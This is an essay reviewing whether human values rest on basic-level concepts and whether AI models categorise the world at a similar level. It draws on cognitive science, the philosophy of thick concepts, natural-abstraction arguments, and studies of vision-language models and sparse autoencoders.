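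Attributes are "finer" than basic-level concepts in a different way from subordinate categories. A Granny Smith is a kind of apple, whereas sweetness is a property that apples share with cakes. If people value attributes, their values may not sit at any level of a taxonomy. Categories would still help people guess which attributes something has. Someone who hears "apple" can guess roughly how sweet and filling it will be. Category utility measures how much a category helps with such guesses, if we give more weight to the attributes people care about. A person could therefore use the concept "apple" in nearly every decision about fruit, and it would be hard to tell from those decisions whether they valued apples or only sweetness.

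Food is the most favourable case for this theory, because bodies need nutrients and we can measure how much of each a food contains. It is much less clear what the equivalent of nutrients would be for friendship. Lancaster also recognised that combining goods can create new characteristics. A dinner party, for example, can offer more than the same food and the same company separately. If that happens often, we won't be able to calculate the value of the whole from the characteristics of its parts.

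Reward signals in the brain help to explain how people learn to want things, but they are not usually what people want. A mother would presumably refuse a pill that made her feel certain her daughter was safe while leaving the daughter in danger, because she wants her daughter to be safe, not just to feel certain of it.

*Ah Motiva 2* (2025), an essay about how minds come to have values, argues that a human value is spread across the mind rather than contained in one concept, plan or piece of brain. It calls such values "diasystemic". Suppose someone meets an old friend after many years apart and feels a sudden warmth. The feeling may soon fade, because they have lost the habits of spending time together that used to make up the friendship. On this account, the concept "friend" is one part of valuing a friend, alongside emotions, skills and routines that may each involve different levels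 of description. The essay leaves open whether a more neatly designed mind could keep its values separate from everything else. If human values are spread out in this way, finding the concept "friend" in an AI would give us only part of what people value in friendship.

### This child and this house

The most direct challenge to the value claim is that people often love particular things, as that woman loved her father. We can test whether someone values a particular thing or a category by offering a replacement that fits the category just as well. Someone who wants a litre of milk won't mind which carton they get, but parents would not accept another child in place of their own, even one who was just as clever and kind. The people in the bird survey may have imagined an individual bird, but they presumably didn't care which 2,000 birds the covers saved, so by this test they weren't valuing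 particular birds.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing particular things. Someone can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and so want to keep it even if they could replace it with something slightly better. A lover of old buildings may feel this way about a chapel they have never visited. Someone can also value a thing because of its connection with their own life. Cohen felt this way about an eraser he had used for decades, and would not have wanted to swap it even for one worn to exactly the same shape.

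Children also prefer some originals to copies. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuring trick to persuade young children that a machine could make perfect copies of objects. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as a blanket, than a copy of another toy. A child's preference for their own blanket is less likely than an adult's preference for an original to have been learned from books or other people.

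Philosophers of love disagree about how to explain this. If a man loves his wife because she is funny and brave, it seems that he should be equally happy with an exact duplicate, and should leave her if he meets someone funnier and braver. Niko Kolodny answers that the relationship is itself a reason for love. A father's reason for loving a girl is that she is his daughter, which no duplicate would be. On this view, the reason does include a fairly ordinary category, "daughter", but the word describes how two particular people are related, and the father's love doesn't extend to everyone's daughters.

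Pets may be an exception to Atran's suggestion that people recognise one another as individuals but animals by species. Medin and Atran think that people treat pets as individuals by extending to them the abilities they use for other people, such as recognising faces and using proper names. A farmer could therefore think of his dog as an individual, even if he thinks of his sheep just as sheep. If so, how much people care about something may help determine whether they think of it as an individual.

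Even so, people need categories to decide what counts as the same thing. A family can replace the roof, the windows and eventually most of the walls of their house, and still feel that they live in the house they love. If they knocked it down, they wouldn't feel that way about the pile of original bricks. Philosophers call a concept that settles such questions a "sortal". Many of the usual examples, such as "dog" and "house", are basic-level concepts. "Puppy" is too narrow, because Rex is still the same dog when he grows up, and "physical object" is too vague to determine which changes he could survive. Basic-level concepts may therefore be important to people's values even when they value an individual. These concepts determine whether the loved thing still exists, although they don't explain why anyone loves it.

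### One forest, three ways of treating it

Even if people all valued things at the same level, they could still disagree about which things at that level were worth protecting. *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* (Atran, Medin and Ross, 2004) compares three groups who live in the same Guatemalan rainforest: the native Itzaj Maya, Q'eqchi' Maya who moved there from the highlands, and Spanish-speaking immigrants known as Ladinos. The sorting experiments it cites involved the Itzaj and several populations in Mexico and the United States, but not the two immigrant groups. It is reasonable to infer that these groups share the Itzaj taxonomy, because folk taxonomies are so similar across cultures.

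The three groups had very different ideas about how the forest works. The Q'eqchi' thought that plants help animals but that animals hardly affect plants. They agreed on only 10 of 812 possible effects of an animal on a plant. The Ladinos largely agreed with the Itzaj about how plants help animals, but thought that fruit-eating animals harm the trees. The Itzaj had a more detailed view, in which an animal that crunches through a soft seed destroys it, but one that swallows a hard seed may carry it somewhere else to grow. People can hold these different beliefs without having different categories of tree or animal.

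Itzaj farming did the most to preserve the forest and Q'eqchi' farming the least, with Ladino farming in between. The researchers' measurements of plots, trees and soil confirmed what people told them. Among the Itzaj, a tree species' usefulness and how important Itzaj men thought it was to the forest spirits both predicted whether people protected it. Many Ladinos and Q'eqchi' also said they believed in forest spirits, but they didn't agree about which species the spirits preferred, and their beliefs had no reliable connection with how they farmed.

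Atran and colleagues asked staff from conservation and development organisations to rank the same trees by their importance to the forest. The top four were mahogany, tropical cedar, allspice and chicle, which are also the most important for export. The staff's rankings explained 72% of the variation in the Ladinos' rankings and 44% of the variation in the Itzaj's. They had least in common with Itzaj men's views of what the spirits preferred and with Itzaj ratings of how many other species each tree interacts with.

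These results offer some support for the value claim. The Itzaj think of forest spirits as speaking for particular species, and they decide species by species which trees to protect. They therefore seem to value trees at the same level at which they reason about them, the level of "mahogany". But everyone in the study could rank the same species, and they ranked them differently, so learning exactly which trees the Itzaj call mahogany would not tell an AI whether to cut one down.

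### Three senses of "bottom out"

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different senses in which values might "bottom out". One sense is what people say they care about, and the evidence for this includes Schwartz's surveys, the chatbot conversations and the amounts people offered to save birds. People's answers range from abstract values to a typical bird, largely because the researchers chose what to ask and how to record it. Another sense is which concepts predict people's choices. Attributes predict choices well for food, and species do so for the trees that the Itzaj protect. A third sense is where people's reasons end, and the strongest answer there is often a particular person or thing.

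The value claim is about what people *ultimately* care about, so it is closest to the question about reasons, where the middle level has the least direct support. The best evidence for that level, valuation by prototype, comes from what people say they would pay in a hypothetical situation. A mother's reasons may well end with the son she loves rather than with the concept "child", even though that concept helps determine who he is.

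## Do value concepts follow the natural groupings of the world?

People can notice that chairs are alike without caring about them, because the features of chairs occur together. A program built only to predict features could therefore discover the category by clustering, or grouping similar things. If value concepts are like this, an AI could find them without sharing anyone's values. "Person", "death", "cruelty" and "consent" are good test cases because people care about all four and argue about their boundaries.

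### Poisons, kidneys and brains

In *Unnatural Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that people draw some category boundaries according to their values, so a search for similar things won't find those boundaries. For example, the poisons hemlock, cyanide and viper venom seem to have little in common except their effect on the body. A fatal poison is, roughly, a substance that kills someone who takes a small dose. This definition is indirect, but anyone who knows what "dead" means can test whether a substance fits it.

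Suppose one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to keep breathing while a hospital feeds it. Most people would call only the second poison fatal. Yudkowsky argues that both destroy an organ, but we care much more about brains than kidneys, and we want a word for the outcomes we most need to avoid. Sorting poisons by colour would be easier, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

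This example is weaker than it looks. Someone who has lost a kidney can still talk, work and recognise their friends, so even an observer with no feelings about people would have reason to treat the two poisons differently.

The intermediate cases are harder. Terri Schiavo was an American woman who lived for years with severe brain damage while her family fought in court over her feeding tube. A scan could show how much of her cortex was left, but people had to agree which facts mattered before it could show whether she was still a person. Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it, and he thinks most of the things people value for their own sake are like this. For example, whether constant electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre is "true happiness" depends on whether you think that kind of pleasure is good.

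"Death" used to be a tidier category. Breathing, heartbeat and thought usually stopped within minutes of one another, so people could define death by any of the three and nearly always get the same answer. They rarely had to decide which mattered most. With modern medicine, one can stop long before the others. Yudkowsky notes that in an earlier age Schiavo would have stopped breathing much sooner.

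The same word can also be natural for one purpose and unnatural for another. If you only want to hold papers together, you can test whether something is a paperclip by trying it. But suppose someone values paperclips for their own sake and trains an AI to recognise them, using staples and glue sticks as near misses. The AI passes every test, then considers making molecule-sized paperclips, which its owner had never thought of. The owner might have decided, after much thought, that these weren't real paperclips, but no experiment on the objects could reveal that. The AI could ask, but it would then need to know what counts as asking and who counts as the owner.

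A commenter on the essay points out that two people describing the world can draw a boundary in slightly different places without trouble if nothing real falls between their lines. But someone giving an agent a goal has to communicate the whole boundary, because the agent may create things that fall in the gap.

### Is a chimpanzee a person?

A similar problem arises when people learn more about what a person is made of. In everyday life we can treat a person as a single unit, as the diamond maximiser first treated a carbon atom. This works well as long as everything we meet is either a typical person or nothing like one.

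Neuroscience describes people in terms of brain regions and abilities instead. Chimpanzees have many of the same brain regions, but a smaller frontal cortex. They have some empathy and can work out how to get what they want, but they lack recursive language, which lets humans put one sentence inside another. Even if everyone accepts these facts, we still have to restate "person" in the new terms, and there is more than one way to do it.

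We could count anything that can plan and feel empathy as a person, or we could require recursive language as well. Both rules count typical adults as persons and exclude stones, so nearly all the clear cases from which we learned the word fit both. But chimpanzees are persons under the first rule and not under the second. Whoever chooses a rule is deciding how much chimpanzees matter, even if they think they are only clarifying a definition. The diamond maximiser has to make the same kind of choice about whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

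Both rules also exclude newborn babies, who can't plan yet. Most people would reject the rules for that reason, using their moral judgement to correct the definition.

A program that grouped animals by their features would probably separate humans from chimpanzees, because living humans are much more similar to one another than to chimpanzees. But that gap is so wide partly because intermediate species, such as *Homo erectus*, died out. If they had survived, the gap might have been much harder to see, and it is hard to believe that their survival would change how we ought to treat chimpanzees.

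### Thick concepts

Moral philosophers have had a parallel debate since the mid-twentieth century. In 1985 Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" for concepts such as "cruel", "generous" and "courageous", which both describe and evaluate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, calling an act selfish normally condemns it, but a bad act is selfish only if the person put themselves first. "Good" and "wrong" are thin concepts, because they evaluate something without describing it in much detail.

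The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that we can't always split a value concept into a description and a verdict. If we could, an outsider who understood only the description could apply the word correctly to new cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* describes someone who doesn't understand the sexual morality behind the word "chaste". McDowell thought such a person couldn't predict what a community would call chaste without at least trying to make sense of what its members admire, though the person wouldn't have to admire it too.

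A common explanation for why the outsider would fail is that value concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the things they apply to have nothing in common that we could identify without using values. The philosopher Margaret Little gives the example of cruelty, which can include kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party. Without using the idea of cruelty, it's hard to say what these have in common that a painful spinal tap lacks. Simon Kirchin describes a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, but it might be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing it might be kinder.

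If shapelessness is true, a program couldn't discover cruelty by looking for similarities in value-free data about people's actions, however much data it had. But the evidence for shapelessness is weak. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature. The strongest conclusion anyone had explicitly defended was that it might be true for all we know.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that a word applies to things because of how those things are, which they think rules out shapelessness. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), the philosopher Tsu replies that this argument isn't compelling. It does seem to have a gap, since the facts about each act could settle whether it is cruel even if cruel acts had no other feature in common.

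Unlike McDowell's outsider, an AI that learns from human writing has huge numbers of examples of people praising, blaming and explaining themselves, so it could learn to predict what a community admires without admiring it. Shapelessness would prevent it from finding cruelty in descriptions of behaviour alone, but not necessarily in descriptions that also include people's reactions.

### Can we separate description from evaluation?

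R. M. Hare thought that McDowell's outsider could succeed by looking at what the community calls chaste, noticing what those cases have in common, and using the similarities to classify new ones. McDowell's followers answer that the similarities that matter are evaluative. Hare's reply therefore works only if shapelessness is false, which is the point in dispute.

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that the outsider would fail but deny that this makes description and evaluation inseparable. On their account, the description may only narrow the possibilities, and the evaluation selects among them. For example, one person might think that a just distribution gives everyone equal shares, while another thinks that shares should depend on merit, and both would be using "just" properly. Someone who praised generosity to a stranger as "just" in this sense would be misusing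 the word, because such an act isn't a distribution.

They argue that other concepts include an evaluation as part of their description. Courage involves accepting the risk of harm for the sake of something good enough to justify it. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous if Greek civilisation was worth preserving, but someone who risks death to keep a nickel from a robber is foolhardy. Distinguishing courage from foolhardiness therefore requires knowing what is worth the risk.

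The same approach answers an objection by Hilary Putnam, who thought that no analysis of this kind could capture cruelty. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they weren't usually being cruel. Someone who deliberately stops a young person from developing a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any pain. Elstein and Hurka suggest that cruelty means causing something bad because you want it to happen or don't care whether it does. This covers both of Putnam's cases, but you can only apply it if you know what is bad for people.

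Their discussion of nepotism shows how precisely values can set a boundary. Suppose a mother cares 20 times as much about her own child's happiness as about a stranger's. She is guilty of nepotism if you think parents should care 10 times as much, but not if you think the right figure is 30. You couldn't work out which figure is right even from perfect data about how much parents favour their children.

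These replies may save the view that thick concepts have separate parts, but they don't help a program that ignores values. On Elstein and Hurka's account, such a program might learn that only distributions can be just, but not which ones are. Among the philosophers discussed here, only Hare thought an outsider could learn exactly which things a thick concept applies to.

Väyrynen's reply is more encouraging for anyone who wants to find value concepts in an AI. "Horse" and "red" are also hard to define in other terms, so our inability to define "cruel" without using the idea of cruelty may have nothing to do with values. Programs can learn to recognise horses without a definition, so the lack of one is poor evidence that they couldn't learn to recognise cruelty.

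Some concepts seem to have two separate standards, one descriptive and one evaluative. In one sense, anyone who makes sculptures for a living is an artist. But someone might deny that a particular sculptor is a *true* artist because the work falls short of what they think art should be. Philosophers call these "dual character concepts", although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "artist" may simply have two meanings. A program that grouped people by what they do all day would probably find artists in the first sense but have much more trouble finding them in the second.

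### Values as branching patterns

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more optimistic. *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses trees as an example. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but nothing labelled "tree". Yet many neural networks trained only to make predictions have a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps what is useful for predicting distant things, including other trees, and leaves out details such as the positions of molecules.

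Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Trees are complicated products of evolution, yet "tree" is a simple and useful concept. A simple concept might likewise capture human values, even though they are a jumble of tendencies that happened to help our ancestors reproduce.

One commenter objected that tree branches are chaotic, so if human values resemble them, they may not form a natural category at all. Wentworth replied that although the position of each branch is partly random, the overall distribution of lengths and angles is fairly simple and stable. This distribution is one of the main things that make a tree species recognisable.

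This answer is good for learning what humans typically value, but less helpful for learning what a particular person values. Knowing how oaks usually branch doesn't tell you where the lowest branch is on a particular oak. Similarly, a summary of human values might include the fact that most people love their parents, but it wouldn't tell you that a particular woman loves a particular man.

Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict things would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He later said he had explained this badly and meant that the *things people care about* are natural abstractions, which he gave at least an 85% chance in a later comment. He was agnostic about whether "human values" as a whole are a natural abstraction. This clarification brings him closer to the value claim, although he doesn't say that the things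 people care about are at any particular level. Both percentages are his personal estimates.

### What people can learn from a few examples

Wentworth's quick test for whether a concept is natural is whether people can usually understand it from a few examples, without a definition. He thinks "human values" clearly passes. "Evolutionary fitness" may not, because people usually misunderstand it until they see the formal definition.

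This test is worth taking seriously because a few examples leave many possible categories. You can divide 20 objects into members and non-members of a category in more than a million ways. If a teacher correctly labels five of the objects, 32,768 possibilities remain. A child who still picks the right one must have ruled out nearly all the others in advance, or at least treated them as very unlikely.

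But the test doesn't show *why* the child ruled them out. The objects may fall into groups that any learner would notice, or it may be that the child and the teacher both have human brains and care about similar things. Another commenter argued that people develop concepts like "tree" to make predictions, but develop value concepts to choose actions that reward them. If so, a learner with different rewards might not find these value concepts at all. The fact that people learn "cruel" easily is therefore good evidence that the concept is natural for humans, but weaker evidence that it would be natural for an AI.

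An AI that has to deal with people might learn the concept of human values even if it doesn't follow a natural grouping of the world. One commenter compared human values with the shape of the human body. Most alien civilisations would probably have the concept of a sphere, but few would think of the exact shape of a human body. If they met humans, though, they would soon need a way to represent it. Similarly, an AI trained on human data has a reason to represent what people value, even if no other AI would have any use for the concept.

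People also tend to learn concepts from easy examples. A parent might explain "cruel" by telling a child not to pull the cat's tail, but probably wouldn't mention a surgeon working without anaesthetic. Quick learning is therefore better evidence about a concept's clear cases than about its boundary.

### Is "human values" only a label?

A more basic objection is that the term "human values", unlike "tree", doesn't refer to anything that exists. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that psychologists invented the term in the middle of the twentieth century as one of many ways to describe the mind. We could also describe the mind in terms of drives, social norms or Freud's theory. An AI might find a description that predicts behaviour better than any of these and contains nothing we would call values.

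Wentworth replied that people wanted things, and knew that other people wanted things, long before there were psychologists. He cares about aligning an AI with what people want, not with a psychologist's definition. Others generally know what he means without a definition, which he thinks is evidence that the concept is natural.

The commenter answered with the example of someone fasting, who wants to eat but has decided not to and would like a robot to respect that decision. Wentworth thought the two of them were trying to describe the same thing in different words. He added that a robot shouldn't care *only* about people's decisions, because decisions aren't enough to determine what someone values.

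Wentworth is right that the idea of wanting something isn't a recent invention. But the fasting example shows that several natural concepts are close together. An AI could understand both hunger and decisions perfectly, and we would still have to tell it which should determine whether it makes lunch.

### A natural core and a disputed boundary

Yudkowsky and Wentworth may both be right if they are talking about different parts of the same concepts. A concept's clear cases can follow a natural grouping even if its boundary depends on people's values.

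| Concept | A clear case | A disputed case |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A typical adult | A chimpanzee |
| Death | A cold body with no heartbeat | A breathing body with almost no working cortex |
| Cruelty | Torturing a cat for fun | Forgetting to invite someone to a party |
| Consent | Asking for an operation after learning about the risks | Signing the form without reading it |

Even "tree" has disputed cases. One commenter predicted that neural networks trained on different data would often classify borderline examples differently, which might include saplings, logs or plastic Christmas trees. Hardly anyone cares which of these count as trees, but deciding what counts as a person can be a matter of life and death.

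Some cores are also easier to find than others. Typical adults have faces, speak and walk upright, and dead bodies are cold and still, so a program that looked for features that go together would probably find both groups. Most consent looks like an ordinary "yes" or a signature, but so does a signature given at gunpoint. We don't count that as consent, because we use the concept to decide whether someone may go ahead. To find even the core of "consent", a program would have to consider why people agreed as well as what they said. (Samuel Scheffler gave "consent" as one of several concepts that are hard to classify as either thick or thin, and Williams later agreed that there is an important group between the two.)

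The clear cases of cruelty have even less in common on the surface. Torturing a cat doesn't look much like mocking someone's stammer. They share mainly the motive and the harm. This makes "cruelty" resemble Rosch's superordinate categories, such as "tool", whose members share a function but few other features. If cruelty belongs to a taxonomy at all, the basic level might be "bullying" or "torture", one step below the word people use for the value. "Just" may also have a natural core, but a small one. People who favour equal shares and people who favour merit would agree that equally deserving people should get the same amount, but might agree on little else.

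The core cases of value concepts give some support to the claim that human values bottom out in basic-level concepts. Some philosophers think a category is natural if it is useful to agents with many different aims. For example, the distinction between living and dead is useful to doctors, insurers and scavenging animals. If many of the things people care about belong to such categories, human value concepts aren't arbitrary, and an AI with other aims might have similar concepts. But this doesn't show that all these concepts are at the basic level. "Person" might be, but "cruelty" is probably above it.

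The boundaries of concepts give us a reason to doubt that finding the right level would tell us what people value. Two people could both care about persons, at the same level and with the same clear cases in mind, and still disagree about whether chimpanzees are persons. Their views may also change, and Yudkowsky sees moral argument as a way of redrawing these boundaries and so changing what people value. Someone who became convinced that chimpanzees are persons would still use the concept "person" at the same level, but would now have a reason to object to keeping chimpanzees in laboratories.

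## Do AI systems sort the world at the same level?

An AI could use similar names for things to those people use without organising information internally in a similar way, or the reverse. The mapping claim depends mainly on internal organisation, because a translator works from an AI's internal state rather than its answers. But answers are easier to collect, and one study has looked for a basic level in the names that AI models give to pictures.

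### Naming 28,250 pictures

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D, two small models that take pictures and text as input and answer in text. They took 50 pictures from each of the 565 categories (such as "anteater" and "anchor") in Ecoset, an image collection, and asked each model to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. They counted an answer as basic-level if it contained the category's name.

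They then repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to act as an expert. The model had to give the word for an expert on whatever the picture showed, claim to be one, and then describe the subject. The published counts give these percentages of answers containing the category's name:

| Pictures and prompt | Llama | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| All, ordinary prompt | 60.3% | 52.3% |
| Living things, ordinary prompt | 63.0% | 54.0% |
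| Non-living things, ordinary prompt | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| All, expert prompt | 54.4% | 49.2% |
| Living things, expert prompt | 60.0% | 48.9% |
| Non-living things, expert prompt | 51.3% | 49.4% |

Sawyer and colleagues concluded that the models, like people, tend to categorise things at the basic level, and that in both, this tendency weakens with expertise and for artefacts.

Sawyer and colleagues counted a model's preference as human-like if it used basic-level names more than 50% of the time, because people use those names most often. But the most common of three names could have a share of only 34%, and a model that answered with random words would almost never produce the right label, so 50% is neither a human rate nor a chance rate. In Rosch's naming study, nearly 99% of the names were basic-level, but that isn't a fair comparison either, because the study used different pictures and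 instructions, and Sawyer and colleagues didn't ask people to describe the Ecoset pictures.

The researchers also treated all the other answers as more general or more specific names, but some may have been synonyms or mistakes. Simple word matching would fail to match "plane" with "airplane", although both are at the same level, and would match "kitchen chair" with "chair", although "kitchen chair" is more specific. The Ecoset labels are based on word frequency and ratings of how concrete words are, and Sawyer and colleagues accept that other ways of finding the basic level might give different results.

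### Recalculating the statistics

To check whether the differences could be due to chance, the researchers divided each one by its expected random variation. A result above about 2 normally counts as significant. For Llama, the expert prompt lowered the rate by 5.8 percentage points and the expected variation is 0.42 points, so the result should be about 14, but the published figure is 77. The other published figures don't follow from the counts either.

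| Comparison | Llama, published | Llama, recalculated | Molmo, published | Molmo, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and expert prompts | 77 | 14.0 | 17 | 7.3 |
| Living and non-living, ordinary prompt | 38 | 7.0 | 30 | 4.4 |
| Living and non-living, expert prompt | 50 | 14.1 | 9 | −0.7 |

Most of the differences remain significant after this correction, but one disappears. Under the expert prompt, Molmo used the label about equally often for living and non-living things.

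The recalculated figures still treat every picture as a separate piece of evidence. If a model calls one airplane a "plane", it will probably do the same with many of the other 49. The standard correction is to divide each figure by √(1 + 49*r*), where *r* is the correlation between answers within a category. With an *r* of 0.24, Llama's 7.0 for living and non-living things under the ordinary prompt falls to about 2. Molmo's figure falls to about 2 with an *r* of 0.08. The true correlation could easily be higher than either value, since it would be about a third if the categories' match rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The difference between living and non-living things may therefore only reflect which categories happen to be in Ecoset.

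The drop under the expert prompt is better supported, because both prompts used the same pictures and many of the differences between categories cancel out. But it's hard to interpret because the researchers cut every answer off after 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The claim to be an expert used up some of these, so some answers may have ended before they named the object. The drop is also small compared with the effect that real expertise had on how Tanaka and Taylor's dog and bird experts named things.

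The remaining finding is that two models often use everyday names for things. We would expect this of any system trained on human text, whatever its internal categories are like.

### Names and internal structure

Models don't always match the human level, even in their choice of words. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed well with people about typical colours, but used 21 common terms across a wider range of colours, compared with the 11 basic terms found in studies of people. Some models had more terms because they added words for lightness. The result shows that a model that learns from human language can still draw finer distinctions than people usually do, although colour terms don't form a taxonomy like Rosch's.

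More recent models also often agree with one another. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word examples of categories such as "gemstone", and in the median category 58% of the answers were the same word. The favourite answer was also the most frequent one in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories, so the models weren't simply repeating the most common word. Agreement was among the lowest for "virtue", where "honesty" made up only 23% of the answers. These results are evidence about which members of a category the models treat as typical, not about the level at which they sort the world.

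Teaching a model names can change its internal structure. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that researchers taught vision-language models names for shapes, including "Mary", "cup" and random strings of letters and digits. Afterwards, it was easier to tell from the models' internal activity which shape they had been shown. However, *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) argues that learning from pictures as well as text mostly affects how a model uses its knowledge of categories, rather than the knowledge itself. Names and internal structure influence each other, but we can't infer one from the other.

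A model's answers can make its concepts look more human than its internal activity suggests. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of similarity judgements, tested a model from the Qwen family. Object similarities inferred from the model's answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's judgements, while similarities measured directly from its internal activity had a correlation of 0.42. For a text-only Llama model, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.49.

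### Comparing concepts with people's

In their main experiment, Du and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects. They used the same 4.7 million sets that people had already judged, drawn from 1,854 everyday objects. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions instead of pictures. The researchers then looked for 66 dimensions that could explain each model's choices, because earlier work had found 66 in people.

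Most of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and 38 of the 66 appeared in both models and in people. The models had separate dimensions for things like vegetables, headwear and frozen treats, whereas people tended to combine vegetables and nuts into one dimension for food. People also used colour and shape more than the models did. Du and colleagues conclude that the models form more specific categories than people do.

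The models made finer distinctions in the upper part of the taxonomy. This doesn't show that they prefer a lower level, because "vegetable" and "headwear" are still superordinate categories, above "carrot" and "hat". Every object in the experiment also had an everyday name such as "almond", so the experiment couldn't show whether "almond" is at a special level. Both models are now long out of date, and GPT-3.5 couldn't see the pictures, so its neglect of colour is unsurprising.

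In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the internal representations of more than 40 language models with classic experiments on human categories, using 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as chairs in "furniture" and robins in "bird". For each model, they grouped items whose representations were close together and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size.

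The models did much worse at representing how typical each item is of its category, such as that people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. For most models, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and how close an item's representation was to that of its category name was below 0.2. However, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models' representations predict human judgements well when the models have to infer a concept from its description. The results may disagree because the low correlations rely on the distance between two words' representations, without prompting the models to judge typicality.

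Neither result shows at which level the models sort things, because Shani and colleagues set the number of groups to match the number of human categories. The grouping program therefore could not produce a finer or coarser division.

They also argued that models compress information more efficiently than people, while people keep more of its meaning. Their measure adds two costs:

*L* = complexity + β × distortion

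Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between each item's representation and the centre of its group. Smaller groups raise complexity and lower distortion, and a low *L* means a good compromise between the two. The models' groups always had a lower *L* than the human categories.

This comparison favours the models by design. The distances come from the models' own representations, and the program that made the groups minimises those same distances. Human categories were very unlikely to score better on that measure, even if they were better at preserving what people know about the items. The result is therefore weak evidence that people and models have different strategies.

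The formula is still useful because it shows how a preferred level can depend on a single number. The toy taxonomy has eight animals in four kinds and two groups, with one feature for each group, six for each kind and one for each animal. When β is 1, as in the study, *L* is 5.9 for one category containing everything, 4.75 for the two groups, 2.5 for the four kinds and 3 for the eight single animals, so the kinds are best. A higher β gives accuracy more weight. The single animals are best when β is above 2, and one category for everything is best when it is below about 0.37. Two systems could represent the same features and make the same kind of trade-off, yet prefer different levels because one had more room to store detail.

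The features may differ too. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,400 words. The models had trouble with the features that people learn through their senses and movements. These features matter here because shared movements, such as sitting down, were part of Rosch's evidence that "chair" is basic. A model trained only on text may have a category for chairs, but it has to learn that category from other features.

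### What 162 vision models share

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, looked for structure that many vision models share. They showed 12 photographs from each of 1,854 basic-level categories to 162 models, and used 50 dimensions to describe the similarities between photographs in each model. Then they measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.

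The most widely shared dimensions mainly captured what kind of thing was in the photograph. In the most shared tenth, about 78% of the variation was between categories. In the least shared tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same category, which can differ in colour, texture or viewpoint. When people labelled a sample of dimensions, they found no clear meaning in 78% of those at the low end of the sharing scale and 4% of those at the high end.

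*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that visual properties dominated the dimensions of a few networks. The 2026 study found otherwise for the dimensions that models share, but not for those specific to one model. Those model-specific dimensions contribute just as much to the model's similarities as the shared ones. Even the most widely shared dimension scored only 0.54 out of 1.

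These results give some support to the idea that different learners arrive at similar concepts, but they aren't evidence for the basic level over other levels. Suppose a dimension for "animal" responds equally to all animals and to nothing else. Its response won't vary among photographs of dogs or among photographs of cats, so all of its variation will be between categories. It would therefore pass this test as easily as a dimension for "dog".

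### Features that split

Similarities describe a model's concepts only indirectly. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the concepts themselves. A neural network's activity at any point is a long list of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list by adding a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns are called features, and people can often interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

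Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for rebuilding the list inaccurately and for using many features at once. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have a single feature for mathematics, which a larger one may replace with separate features for algebra and geometry. This is known as feature splitting. If a model had one natural level of description, we might hope the splitting would stop at that level.

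Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found no such stopping point. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and used two existing ones for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether this helped the smaller one reconstruct the model's activity more accurately. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature dictionary had nothing similar. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already had.

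Some of the features in larger dictionaries were combinations rather than subdivisions. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination, so it needs to activate only "blue square". The penalty on active features therefore favours that feature, even though it adds no information. The combined feature also has two parents, "blue" and "square", so it doesn't fit into a simple taxonomy.

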